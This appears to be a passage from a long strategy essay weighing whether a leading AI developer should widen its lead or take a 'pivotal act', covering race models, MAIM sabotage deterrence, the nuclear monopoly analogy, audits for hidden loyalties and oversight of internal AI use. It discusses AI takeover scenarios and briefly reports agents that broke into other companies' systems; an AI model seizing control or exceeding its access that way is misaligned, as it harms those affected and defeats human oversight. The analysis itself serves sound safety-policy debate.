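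Both sides accept that some human rulers might be worse than extinction, so they disagree partly about how common such people are among those who would seize power. They also disagree about how hard alignment is. Davidson's conclusion is plausible if alignment is easy, because an AI that takes over may still have mostly decent values. If alignment is hard, the AI's goals may be close to random, and even a selfish human would probably be better. The argument is a good reason for planners not to assume that human takeover would be milder than AI takeover, but it doesn't establish the reverse.

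### When loss of control is not worth 0

Davidson's argument makes it unsafe to leave loss of control at 0. If it is worth *u*, the expected value becomes

*p* × (1 − *q* + *qv*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

In the example, the break-even *v* is then about 0.52 + 0.48*u*.

| Value of loss of control (*u*) | Break-even *v* |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |

The better an AI-controlled future would be, the better the leader's rule has to be to justify a wider lead. If the leader's rule would be no better than AI control, a wider lead can't help in this example, because it cuts the chance of shared power from 54 to 37.5 percent. This result depends on *q* rising to 0.5. If *q* rose only to 0.2, the chance of shared power would increase to 60 percent, and a wider lead would help even if the two kinds of takeover were equally bad.

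The relevant *u* may also be higher than for a typical AI takeover. As one of Davidson's readers points out, efforts to improve alignment matter most when developers barely succeed or barely fail. An AI that just missed being aligned is more likely to have kept some human values than one that was never close. The 15 cases in 100 where alignment succeeds only with a wider lead are probably of this kind. A planner who values most AI takeovers at 0 might value these at 0.3, which would raise the break-even *v* to about 0.67.

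People sometimes make the opposite judgement, that a rival's rule would be worse than losing everything. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War attitude "better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In this calculation, that attitude means setting the rival's *v* below *u*. Officials who hold it should be able to explain why, and to say whether they would apply the same standard to an unchecked ruler of their own country.

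### What RAND's model assumes

Much of the formal work on AI races is about whether the competitors would choose to hurry, not whether the winner would use its victory well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries with the same information and the same view of the risks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk.

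Exactly one country builds AGI first. It receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is also positive because the runner-up still benefits from using the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

When its rival holds back, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, before subtracting the cost. This is the improvement in its chance of being first, multiplied by the advantage of being first. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If the cost is 1, both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other holds back.

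Even then, both countries may accelerate. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer the consequences whatever it does, so it has reason to accelerate too and improve its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint as well as a shared understanding of the danger.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose two countries each commit to one pace, with the earlier numbers and a cost of 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back together is stable if it earns each country at least 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn at least 0.8 more, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is close.

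In Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries start level, so there is no lead to widen, and neither is more trustworthy than the other. Intentions could enter the model only through the payoffs. If a country expected a victorious rival to enslave it, *B* might be −10 instead of 4. Its gain from accelerating would then rise from 1.8 to 6, so it would race even at a cost of 3. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs, differing perceptions and private information as extensions for later work. The model also treats each country as a single player, so *A* is the same whether the winner's citizens share the benefits or a dictator keeps them.

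*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise assumes identical players and a catastrophe that affects everyone, but it leaves the loser with almost nothing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do include a lead. Each of their two countries either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that country wins. They allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of a safe victory, and find that a mutual pause can be in both countries' interests.

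The table applies their formulas to a case in which a rival's victory is worth nothing, and both countries consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe victory is good. It also assumes fairly low uncertainty about who will win. If both countries did the same thing, a lead of 0.2 would give the leader an 88 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 would give it 99 percent.

| Lead | Stable outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
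|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, rival races | About 6% |
| 0.5 | Leader pauses, rival races | About 0.4% |

A modest lead makes a mutual pause impossible here, because the country behind has little hope of winning unless it races. Whether the lead improves safety depends on what the two countries would have done if they had been level. The lead raises the risk from zero to about 6 percent if they would have trusted each other enough to pause, but removes more than half of the danger if they would have raced. A very large lead is almost as safe as a mutual pause.

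The leader pauses in this model because the only benefit of speed is a better chance of winning, and that chance is already high. Roussel and colleagues therefore assume, as Armstrong and colleagues do in their race model with enmity, that a leader far enough ahead will use its lead to slow down. A leader that also gained profits or power from moving faster might keep racing however far ahead it was. The model ends when one country wins, so it can't show what a safe victory would mean for everyone else.

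### Common mistakes

People who argue for a wider lead often count the extra months without asking whether the leader will use them for safety. In the example, *p* rises to 0.75 only if it does. If the leader's *v* is 0.7, a narrow lead has an expected value of about 0.58, and a wide lead beats that only if the leader is at least 56 percent likely to use the extra months for safety. If *v* is 0.9, a 17 percent chance is enough. The less a planner can trust the leader with power, the more certain the planner has to be that it will use the lead for safety.

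Aschenbrenner's case for a strong American lead needs evidence that the government would use that lead for safety work, but Rendall and colleagues point to evidence against this. In early 2025, the US government dismissed most of its AI staff, including people working on AI safety, in a cost-cutting drive. The dismissals happened almost two years ago and may reflect carelessness rather than a policy on AI, but they don't suggest that the government was saving its lead for safety work. A planner has to estimate *q* for a friendly country as well as for its rivals.

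Whether a wider lead helps also depends on who would lead if this actor didn't. Suppose a company has a *v* of 0.4. Its narrow lead is worth 0.56 and a wide one 0.53, so widening does slight harm. But suppose that with a narrow lead the company has a 40 percent chance of losing first place to a rival that would build a wide lead, use none of it for safety, and rule with a *v* of −0.5. A future led by that rival is worth only 0.15. The value of the narrow lead then falls to 0.40, and widening is clearly better. Even a 10 percent chance of being overtaken would be enough to make widening the better choice.

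This correction is easy to abuse, because any leader can justify widening its lead by imagining a bad enough rival. If the likely successor is about as trustworthy as the present leader, the risk of being overtaken adds nothing to the case for a wider lead. The successor might also be someone who steals the leader's model. One reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* describes a company that is too cautious to use its best model for AI research but fails to protect the weights. Anyone able and willing to steal them is likely to be worse than the company, so extending its lead without improving its security could mostly benefit the thief.

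A single figure for *v* can hide the most useful information in the calculation. Suppose a planner can't tell whether a leader's *v* is 0.9 or 0.2, and considers both equally likely. The average is 0.55, just above the break-even point, so widening the lead appears to gain only about 0.01. But the actual result would be a gain of about 0.12 if *v* is 0.9, or a loss of about 0.10 if it is 0.2.

If the planner could find out which kind of leader it faced before deciding, the expected value would be 0.63, compared with 0.58 for widening the lead without knowing. The information is therefore worth about 0.05, roughly six times the gain from widening the lead without it. A planner who reports only the average of 0.55 could not notice this, and might use the available time to extend the lead instead of investigating the leader.

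## Deciding whether the leader should take decisive action

A leader far enough ahead could use its AI to stop everyone else from building anything dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for this kind of intervention, called a pivotal act, and AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made the best-known case against planning one. Both think the world needs to change course substantially, but they disagree about who should bring that about.

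### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2022, Yudkowsky predicted that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world with AI, five other actors would be able to as well. An agreement among the large developers would only delay this, because computing and algorithms keep improving and weaker actors would eventually gain the same ability. A leader that builds a safe AI therefore hasn't removed the danger, since someone less careful may build an unsafe one months later.

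Yudkowsky argues that any AI able to stop all other projects must be powerful enough to be dangerous itself, so building one too weak to do harm would not help either. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes this argument and largely accepts it. Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that would stop the other projects is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

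The argument assumes that the leader can align an AI strong enough to overpower its rivals. The leader has to succeed on the first attempt, because failing with an AI that powerful could kill everyone, and it has to know that it has succeeded. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out the decisive action with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to meet even that standard, so his argument is mainly about what alignment research would have to make possible and doesn't justify action by any current company.

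The argument also assumes that at least one other developer is heading for catastrophe, that neither persuasion nor law can stop it in time, and that defence would be inadequate. A reader of Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) asked why a safe leading AI couldn't instead provide vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements. If it could, the leader would not need to shut anyone down. The leader itself would have to judge whether these assumptions hold, although it has an obvious motive to think badly of its rivals.

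### Critch's two objections

Critch agrees that AI could cause extinction and that the world can't safely let every project continue. But Critch objects to one developer planning to stop the others by force, whether through hacking, physical sabotage or threats.

According to Critch, the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with this aim has to recruit people who will treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They will find it hard to work with other institutions and, as the company grows, to trust each other. An executive would have to wonder whether employees who are willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might steal the AI for the same reason. Some employees will leave and talk about the plan. Rivals will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will hurry to act first or defend themselves.

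In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that fear would raise enmity and force the leader to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Intending to perform a pivotal act could therefore use up the safety margin the act was supposed to protect.

Critch's other objection is that many institutions could share the work. A company that develops startling capabilities can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. For example, Critch imagines an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the system on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. The change would then happen piece by piece rather than all at once.

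Critch doesn't promise that this would succeed, and he doesn't rule out force. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to do it.

### Replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds mild only because Critch's description leaves out the violence. Someone would have to monitor the world's computers, decide what to do to countries that refused, and control the weapons. He said he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. Another reader pointed out that an American system might detect a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Firing a pulse weapon at it would resemble a missile attack, and the detector might be wrong.

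This is a good criticism of the example, but it doesn't favour acting alone. Both a company and a group of governments have to decide who may use force, against whom and on whose orders. Governments can do this in a treaty that outsiders can read and dispute, but a company that announced its plan would invite an attack. Yudkowsky later proposed an arrangement between governments. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites his 2023 article, which called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

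A longer reply to Critch's essay on processes is mainly about delay. Its author expects AI to destroy the world within a few years of someone learning how to build AGI, unless a pivotal act or process comes first. Careful projects will already be slower than careless ones, and extra committees might make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster but a disaster more likely overall. The reply compares this to American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but caused much more through the lack of testing. It also warns that having many participants can hide a plan's flaws, and that treating pivotal acts as unmentionable would leave people to improvise one at the last minute.

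The warning about improvising is a reason to discuss pivotal acts openly, which people can do without any company planning one. The objection about delay is harder to answer because it depends on how quickly governments can act. One of Critch's readers complained that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the institutions concerned. Governments have since shown more willingness to intervene. The US government, for example, temporarily took Anthropic's best models off the market. But stopping every dangerous project in the world would be far harder.

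### Why character matters more here than for leads

A company with a long lead can still lose it, and a court or a board can restrain its executives. But a successful pivotal act removes the rivals who might have restrained the leader and may give it the means to ignore everyone else. If the leader turns out to have been a bad choice, the mistake may be impossible to correct.

In the earlier calculation, a wide lead left the leader unchecked in half of the futures where humans keep control. The lead was worthwhile if the leader's rule was worth at least 0.52, compared with 1 for shared power. If a pivotal act improves safety by the same amount but leaves the leader unchecked in 90 percent of those futures, it is worthwhile only if the leader's rule is worth at least 0.76.

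Some participants in the debate over Critch's essays argue that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but that a good actor that happens to become able to perform one should do so. They argue that this rule adds little danger because people who want to seize power will ignore any norm. This argument overlooks untrustworthy leaders who believe they are good.

In a hypothetical group of 100 possible leaders, 50 are trustworthy. All 50 judge themselves trustworthy, but so do 40 of the other 50. A rule that lets leaders act if they judge themselves trustworthy would therefore permit 90 to act, of whom only 50, or 56 percent, are trustworthy. Learning that a leader judges itself trustworthy raises an observer's confidence in it from 50 to only 56 percent.

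The table compares this with an outside check that passes every trustworthy leader and 10 percent of untrustworthy ones. Nobody has shown that a check this accurate exists.

| Share of leaders who are trustworthy | Trustworthy share of self-approved leaders | Trustworthy share of leaders who pass the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% | 91% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% |

Self-approval adds very little in any row, because most untrustworthy leaders would grant it to themselves.

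### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions aren't enough to prevent harm when several actors can each decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take a certain action without the others' consent, and each estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, it still goes ahead when the most optimistic member overestimates its value enough to think it worth taking.

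If *N* actors each have a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five actors each have a 10 percent chance of making the mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 percent. AI companies share much of their evidence, so the true figure would probably be between the two.

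Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor should ask how much it would trust its estimate of an action's benefit if everyone else had decided against acting. A leader that is alone in favour has evidence that its own judgement may be too optimistic, as well as evidence about its rivals. In one of their examples, where typical errors are as large as typical differences in value, two actors should each require an estimated benefit of 0.54 standard deviations before acting, and four should each require one standard deviation.

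But giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If any of five actors can block a beneficial action, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the action fails 41 percent of the time. A majority vote protects against both errors because at least three of the five would have to be wrong. The chance of that is slightly under 1 percent if their errors are independent.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. But people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Bostrom and colleagues also describe Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. The rabbits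 multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. A good record for whistleblowers is also poor evidence for letting an AI company disable its rivals, because such a pivotal act, unlike most acts of defiance, may leave others unable to respond.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might not wait to find out whether a leader means well. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

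The leader's stated intentions make almost no difference to this reasoning. A state that builds a superintelligent AI endangers its rivals if it loses control of the AI and has them at its mercy if it keeps control, so they have reason to stop the project either way. A promise to use the AI kindly would reassure them only if they could rely on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe ways a rival could respond to a state's bid for AI dominance. The rival would begin by spying on developers, then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. It could then openly attack data centres or their power plants by hacking, and as a last resort bomb them or threaten other targets. Moving a data centre underground would give limited protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. Each state would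 expect its bid for dominance to fail, so ideally none would attempt one.

The standoff is supposed to buy time for inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify that ordinary AI services are harmless. Eventually, states might agree on joint off-switches.

MIRI compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weak on several. A threat needs a clear line that the other side must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one such line, but AI takes over research gradually, and a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time it had clearly crossed the line, rivals might have little time left to respond. The proposal also expects states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections,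 but they may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the US and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. A state that believed it was competing for permanent security might consider a delay worth the risk. To deter it, rivals might have to threaten its cities or economy, which could start a wider war.

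Another weakness is that states can misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies who count chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. A state that buys many chips for ordinary cloud services might also look as if it were preparing for superintelligence. If each side fears an attack based on such a mistake, it has reason to attack first. The risk grows with the number of states able to act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If three rivals each had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 27 percent.

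In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford adds that victims might not know who had attacked them or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built up an insurmountable advantage, and that the right safeguards could turn the urge to sabotage into stable deterrence. It is more convincing that states will be tempted to sabotage each other than that they will go no further.

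Even an unstable version of MAIM is a serious obstacle for a leader considering a pivotal act. Rivals will be more suspicious if the leader prepares in secret, and will have a target if it prepares openly. The threat of sabotage applies equally to trustworthy and untrustworthy leaders, so it restrains bad leaders without anyone having to identify them, but it may also delay the most careful project. It offers less protection against a leader that doesn't mind ruin, such as a fanatical faction, or against an executive who plans to seize power only at home.

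### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. It was a democracy and expected others to catch up, so this period is the closest historical test of whether a leader should act while it is ahead.

Fear of a worse rival helped start work on the atomic bomb. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the US would use the bomb offensively.

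In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to end the US monopoly on nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the controls were working, the US would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the US still had weapons and the knowledge to make more. It also expected the US and its friends to control the new authority, as they controlled most votes at the United Nations. Five days later, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, which was to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first and set up controls afterwards. The Soviets insisted on keeping the veto. The US tested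 two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and the plan never took effect.

Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, so he might have rejected any plan. But Soviet officials could object to the terms even if they believed the Americans were sincere. They could not make the US keep its promise, and by the time it was due, they would have given up their best protection if the US broke it. Other actors would face the same problem if an AI leader offered to share power once it had disarmed them.

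Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its temporary nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons, threatening war if necessary. He thought Moscow would probably give in, and that a war would be much worse once both sides had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Russell as proposing preventive nuclear strikes, but he mostly argued for threatening war. The threat would have worked only if the West had been prepared to carry it out. His reasoning closely resembles Yudkowsky's, since both expected something far more dangerous to follow a brief monopoly.

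The US didn't follow Russell's advice. American intelligence overestimated how much time was left. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The US also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the disaster that was supposed to justify acting early has not happened.

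This is modest evidence for restraint. The Cuban Missile Crisis came close to nuclear war. We can't tell from one good outcome whether the odds were good, or what would have happened if the US had issued an ultimatum. The US had few bombs at first, and a war might have killed millions without ending the Soviet programme.

The comparison between AI and early atomic bombs fails in several ways. A superintelligent AI might disarm rivals quickly and with little bloodshed, which early atomic bombs could not do, and this makes decisive action more tempting. But a superintelligent AI might also pursue goals of its own, which a bomb can't. When the Manhattan Project's scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Nobody can make a comparable calculation of the risk from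 a superintelligent AI.

A second country to build nuclear weapons could still restore a balance, because even a few bombs could do terrible damage to the first. A second country to develop superintelligence might be too late to do so, which would make waiting riskier for AI than it was for the bomb. The US government, which built the bomb first, answered to voters and Congress, but the first actor able to perform a pivotal act with AI might be a company.

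### Conditions for a defensible act

Refusing to use force would still be hard to defend if a project really were about to cause human extinction and nothing else could stop it. But a leader's own word is too weak as evidence, so decisive action would be defensible only if it met conditions that other people could confirm.

| Condition | Who would have to confirm it |
|---|---|
| A particular project will probably cause a catastrophe before law or diplomacy can stop it | Technical experts from several countries, including some that distrust the leader |
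| The action is the mildest one that would work, and is reversible where possible | Governments of the countries that it would affect |
| Any AI involved will do what its operators intend, and has no hidden loyalties | Evaluators with full access whom the leader can't dismiss |
| The leader will not keep the power that it gains | The institutions that would share control, before the action begins |

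Outsiders would also have to judge that the leader passes the earlier test of its aims, appetite for risk, competence, accountability and likely future conduct. The condition about giving up power is the hardest to meet. Under the Baruch Plan, rivals would have had to disarm first and trust the leader to follow. A more credible arrangement would give several governments joint control of the system beforehand, so that none could operate it alone. Rivals that shared control would also have less reason to sabotage the system.

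Who votes matters as much as the voting rule. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote limited to actors able to carry out an action leaves out those that never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. A panel of leading AI companies would have this bias. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the case for including everyone affected, and for excluding any participant that intends to go ahead whatever the result. Requiring a large majority would be better than requiring unanimity, which would let the owner of the dangerous project veto action against it.

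Governments would have to set up such a panel in advance, because an emergency might last only days. If there were no time for a full decision, they could authorise a temporary measure, such as cutting power to one data centre for two weeks, that would lapse unless the panel approved it. If the measure were a mistake, the owner would lose two weeks of computing, and every government could still object.

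## What to do when the leader cannot be trusted

Outsiders who decide that a leader is untrustworthy can rarely replace it. They can try to influence it from inside, bind it with rules, spread its advantages to others, change who owns the leading projects, or slow everyone down. All of these require someone other than the leader to be able to act, so they work best before the leader has a decisive strategic advantage.

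### Influence from within

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes something close to Plan D in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagines a company that is rushing to build advanced AI and doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, although about ten of its employees do. These employees can collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, put safety measures in place, and do alignment research. They have little influence, so they have to be easier for the company to tolerate than to fire.

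This limits them to precautions that take few resources and are easy to follow, because colleagues will drop any that slow down their own work. Shlegeris sometimes pictures the team with 3 percent of the company's computing power. One commenter thinks ten people among a thousand researchers would more likely get about 0.3 percent, though that would still be enough for useful work. The commenter also doubts that many useful precautions would leave other people's work undisturbed, with the possible exception of reviewing the actions of the company's own AI afterward.

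Outsiders can help such a team. Shlegeris suggests that if a careless company is clearly ahead, more careful companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety research the leader can adopt rather than on the risks from their own models.

In July 2026, AI company employees tried to use their influence on a much larger scale. Axios reported that 1,134 people published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company. All of the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which gives a later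 count of 1,224 signatories, points out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

Most of them probably risked little by signing. Amodei signed too, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other senior executives did as well. An earlier letter was a harder test of employees' influence, because it opposed something their employers seemed to want. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon then moved its work to other suppliers.

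Trying to influence the leader from within suits a reckless company, whose managers may have misjudged the danger and could still change their minds. It is less suited to an authoritarian state, which can arrest employees who object, or an ideological faction, which will probably have chosen its staff for loyalty. Even in a reckless company, conscientious people may spend years helping a dangerous project run more smoothly, and their presence may reassure outsiders who ought to be worried. Several people have left OpenAI and publicly criticised its attitude to risk. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, although the advice depends on their skills.

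The approach is failing if managers block the team from publishing evidence of danger, stop hiring people who share its concerns, or hide other teams' work from it. Once AI can do most of the research, a few trusted people could run the most advanced project in secret. The ten employees would then have no influence over it and might not know it existed.

### Rules and audits

Rules can restrain a leader who can't be persuaded. Auditing models for hidden loyalties and limiting how companies use them internally would both make it harder to seize power with AI. Auditors need to see the training data and code as well as the finished model. To limit internal use, a company could record what its staff ask its strongest model to do and have people who don't answer to the chief executive review the records.

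Several auditors are better than one if they work independently. If each has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one of three finds it is about 88 percent. If all three rely on AI tools that the leader supplied, they may share a blind spot, and the chance could remain at 50 percent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a first step towards outside audits in the United States. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor,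 both to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. They also hire their own auditors, so they could choose lenient ones. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". But the deadlines will let outsiders see which companies have kept their promises, and Congress could later require the same steps. The Accord is failing if auditors see only models already on sale, if a company can quietly dismiss an auditor who finds problems, or if nobody reacts to a missed deadline.

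In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test and audit them, and admit evaluators to work inside the company. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

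Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, considers the waiting period the most novel part of the plan. He notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so the proposals will face different legislators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic so far as chilly. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Karpf complained in September that Anthropic was already winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

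The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing for some proposals than for others. Risk assessments and audits have fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. A waiting period mainly affects companies with much stronger new models, which are usually the leaders. But if every company has to wait equally long, the leader keeps its lead and might welcome the rule for selfish reasons.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests some useful tests for new rules. The rules shouldn't put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A waiting period passes the first test if it applies to everyone. The risk of misuse depends largely on who decides which models count as "much stronger".

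Rules can restrain a reckless company in a country with effective courts. They do little against an authoritarian state that writes its own laws, or a president plotting with the regulated company. They might restrain an ideological faction, but only if they were in force before it took over and it couldn't repeal them. Their largest drawback may be the power they give officials, since a government can punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows.

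### Spreading access and power

The coups report recommends that AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could find the loopholes the president was trying to use. This protection works even if nobody has identified the untrustworthy leader.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI warns against treating safety as a reason to lock down information and give the best models only to AI companies, the government and chosen partners. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Barak praising AI 2040 for recommending wide distribution instead. AI 2040 also proposes limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to everyone else.

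The risk of misuse depends on how the leader shares a model. Publishing the weights gives everyone permanent access, including terrorists who want to design a pathogen. If the model runs only on the leader's computers, the leader can filter out dangerous requests but can also cut off access during a crisis, when others would need it most. Giving the weights to a few institutions avoids both problems but gives thieves more targets. If 20 institutions each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent.

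Sharing can also intensify a race. A leader that shares its methods with competitors narrows its advantage, which leaves it less room for precautions, although those competitors are also the people best able to inspect its work. Giving access to courts, legislatures and auditors shouldn't intensify the race, because they aren't trying to build the next model.

Better defences would make wide access less dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports work on secure software and hardware, protection against pandemics, and secure supplies of food and other basic resources. He considers this work worthwhile whether or not superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz agrees that the work is worthwhile but thinks it would not be enough if superintelligence arrived.

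Spreading access to advanced AI is most useful against a leader who might seize power, whether a chief executive or a head of government. An authoritarian state is unlikely to share its best AI, but its rivals can share theirs with one another. Wide access is risky if the main worry is an ideological faction, because the faction might get a copy too. The policy is failing if serious misuse increases, if the leader's private models get further ahead of the shared ones, or if recipients lack the computers and expertise to use the shared models.

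### One project or several

Governments could also merge the leading AI projects or create new ones. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging all Western AGI development into one project. They find it very unclear whether this would be good overall, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

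The most obvious benefit of merging Western AI projects is that the companies would no longer race each other. But regulation could also restrain them, and competition gives companies some reasons to be careful, such as wanting to look more responsible than their rivals. Merging might also extend the American lead over China by pooling computing power, which would leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it would be politically harder to slow down an American project created to beat China.

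A single project would probably have better security, but it would also be a more tempting target. If three separate companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 49 percent. A merged project would be safer even if thieves' extra effort doubled its chance of theft to 40 percent. Hadshar and Davidson expect merging to protect models more from minor thieves than from China, which has the resources and motive to attack a well-defended target.

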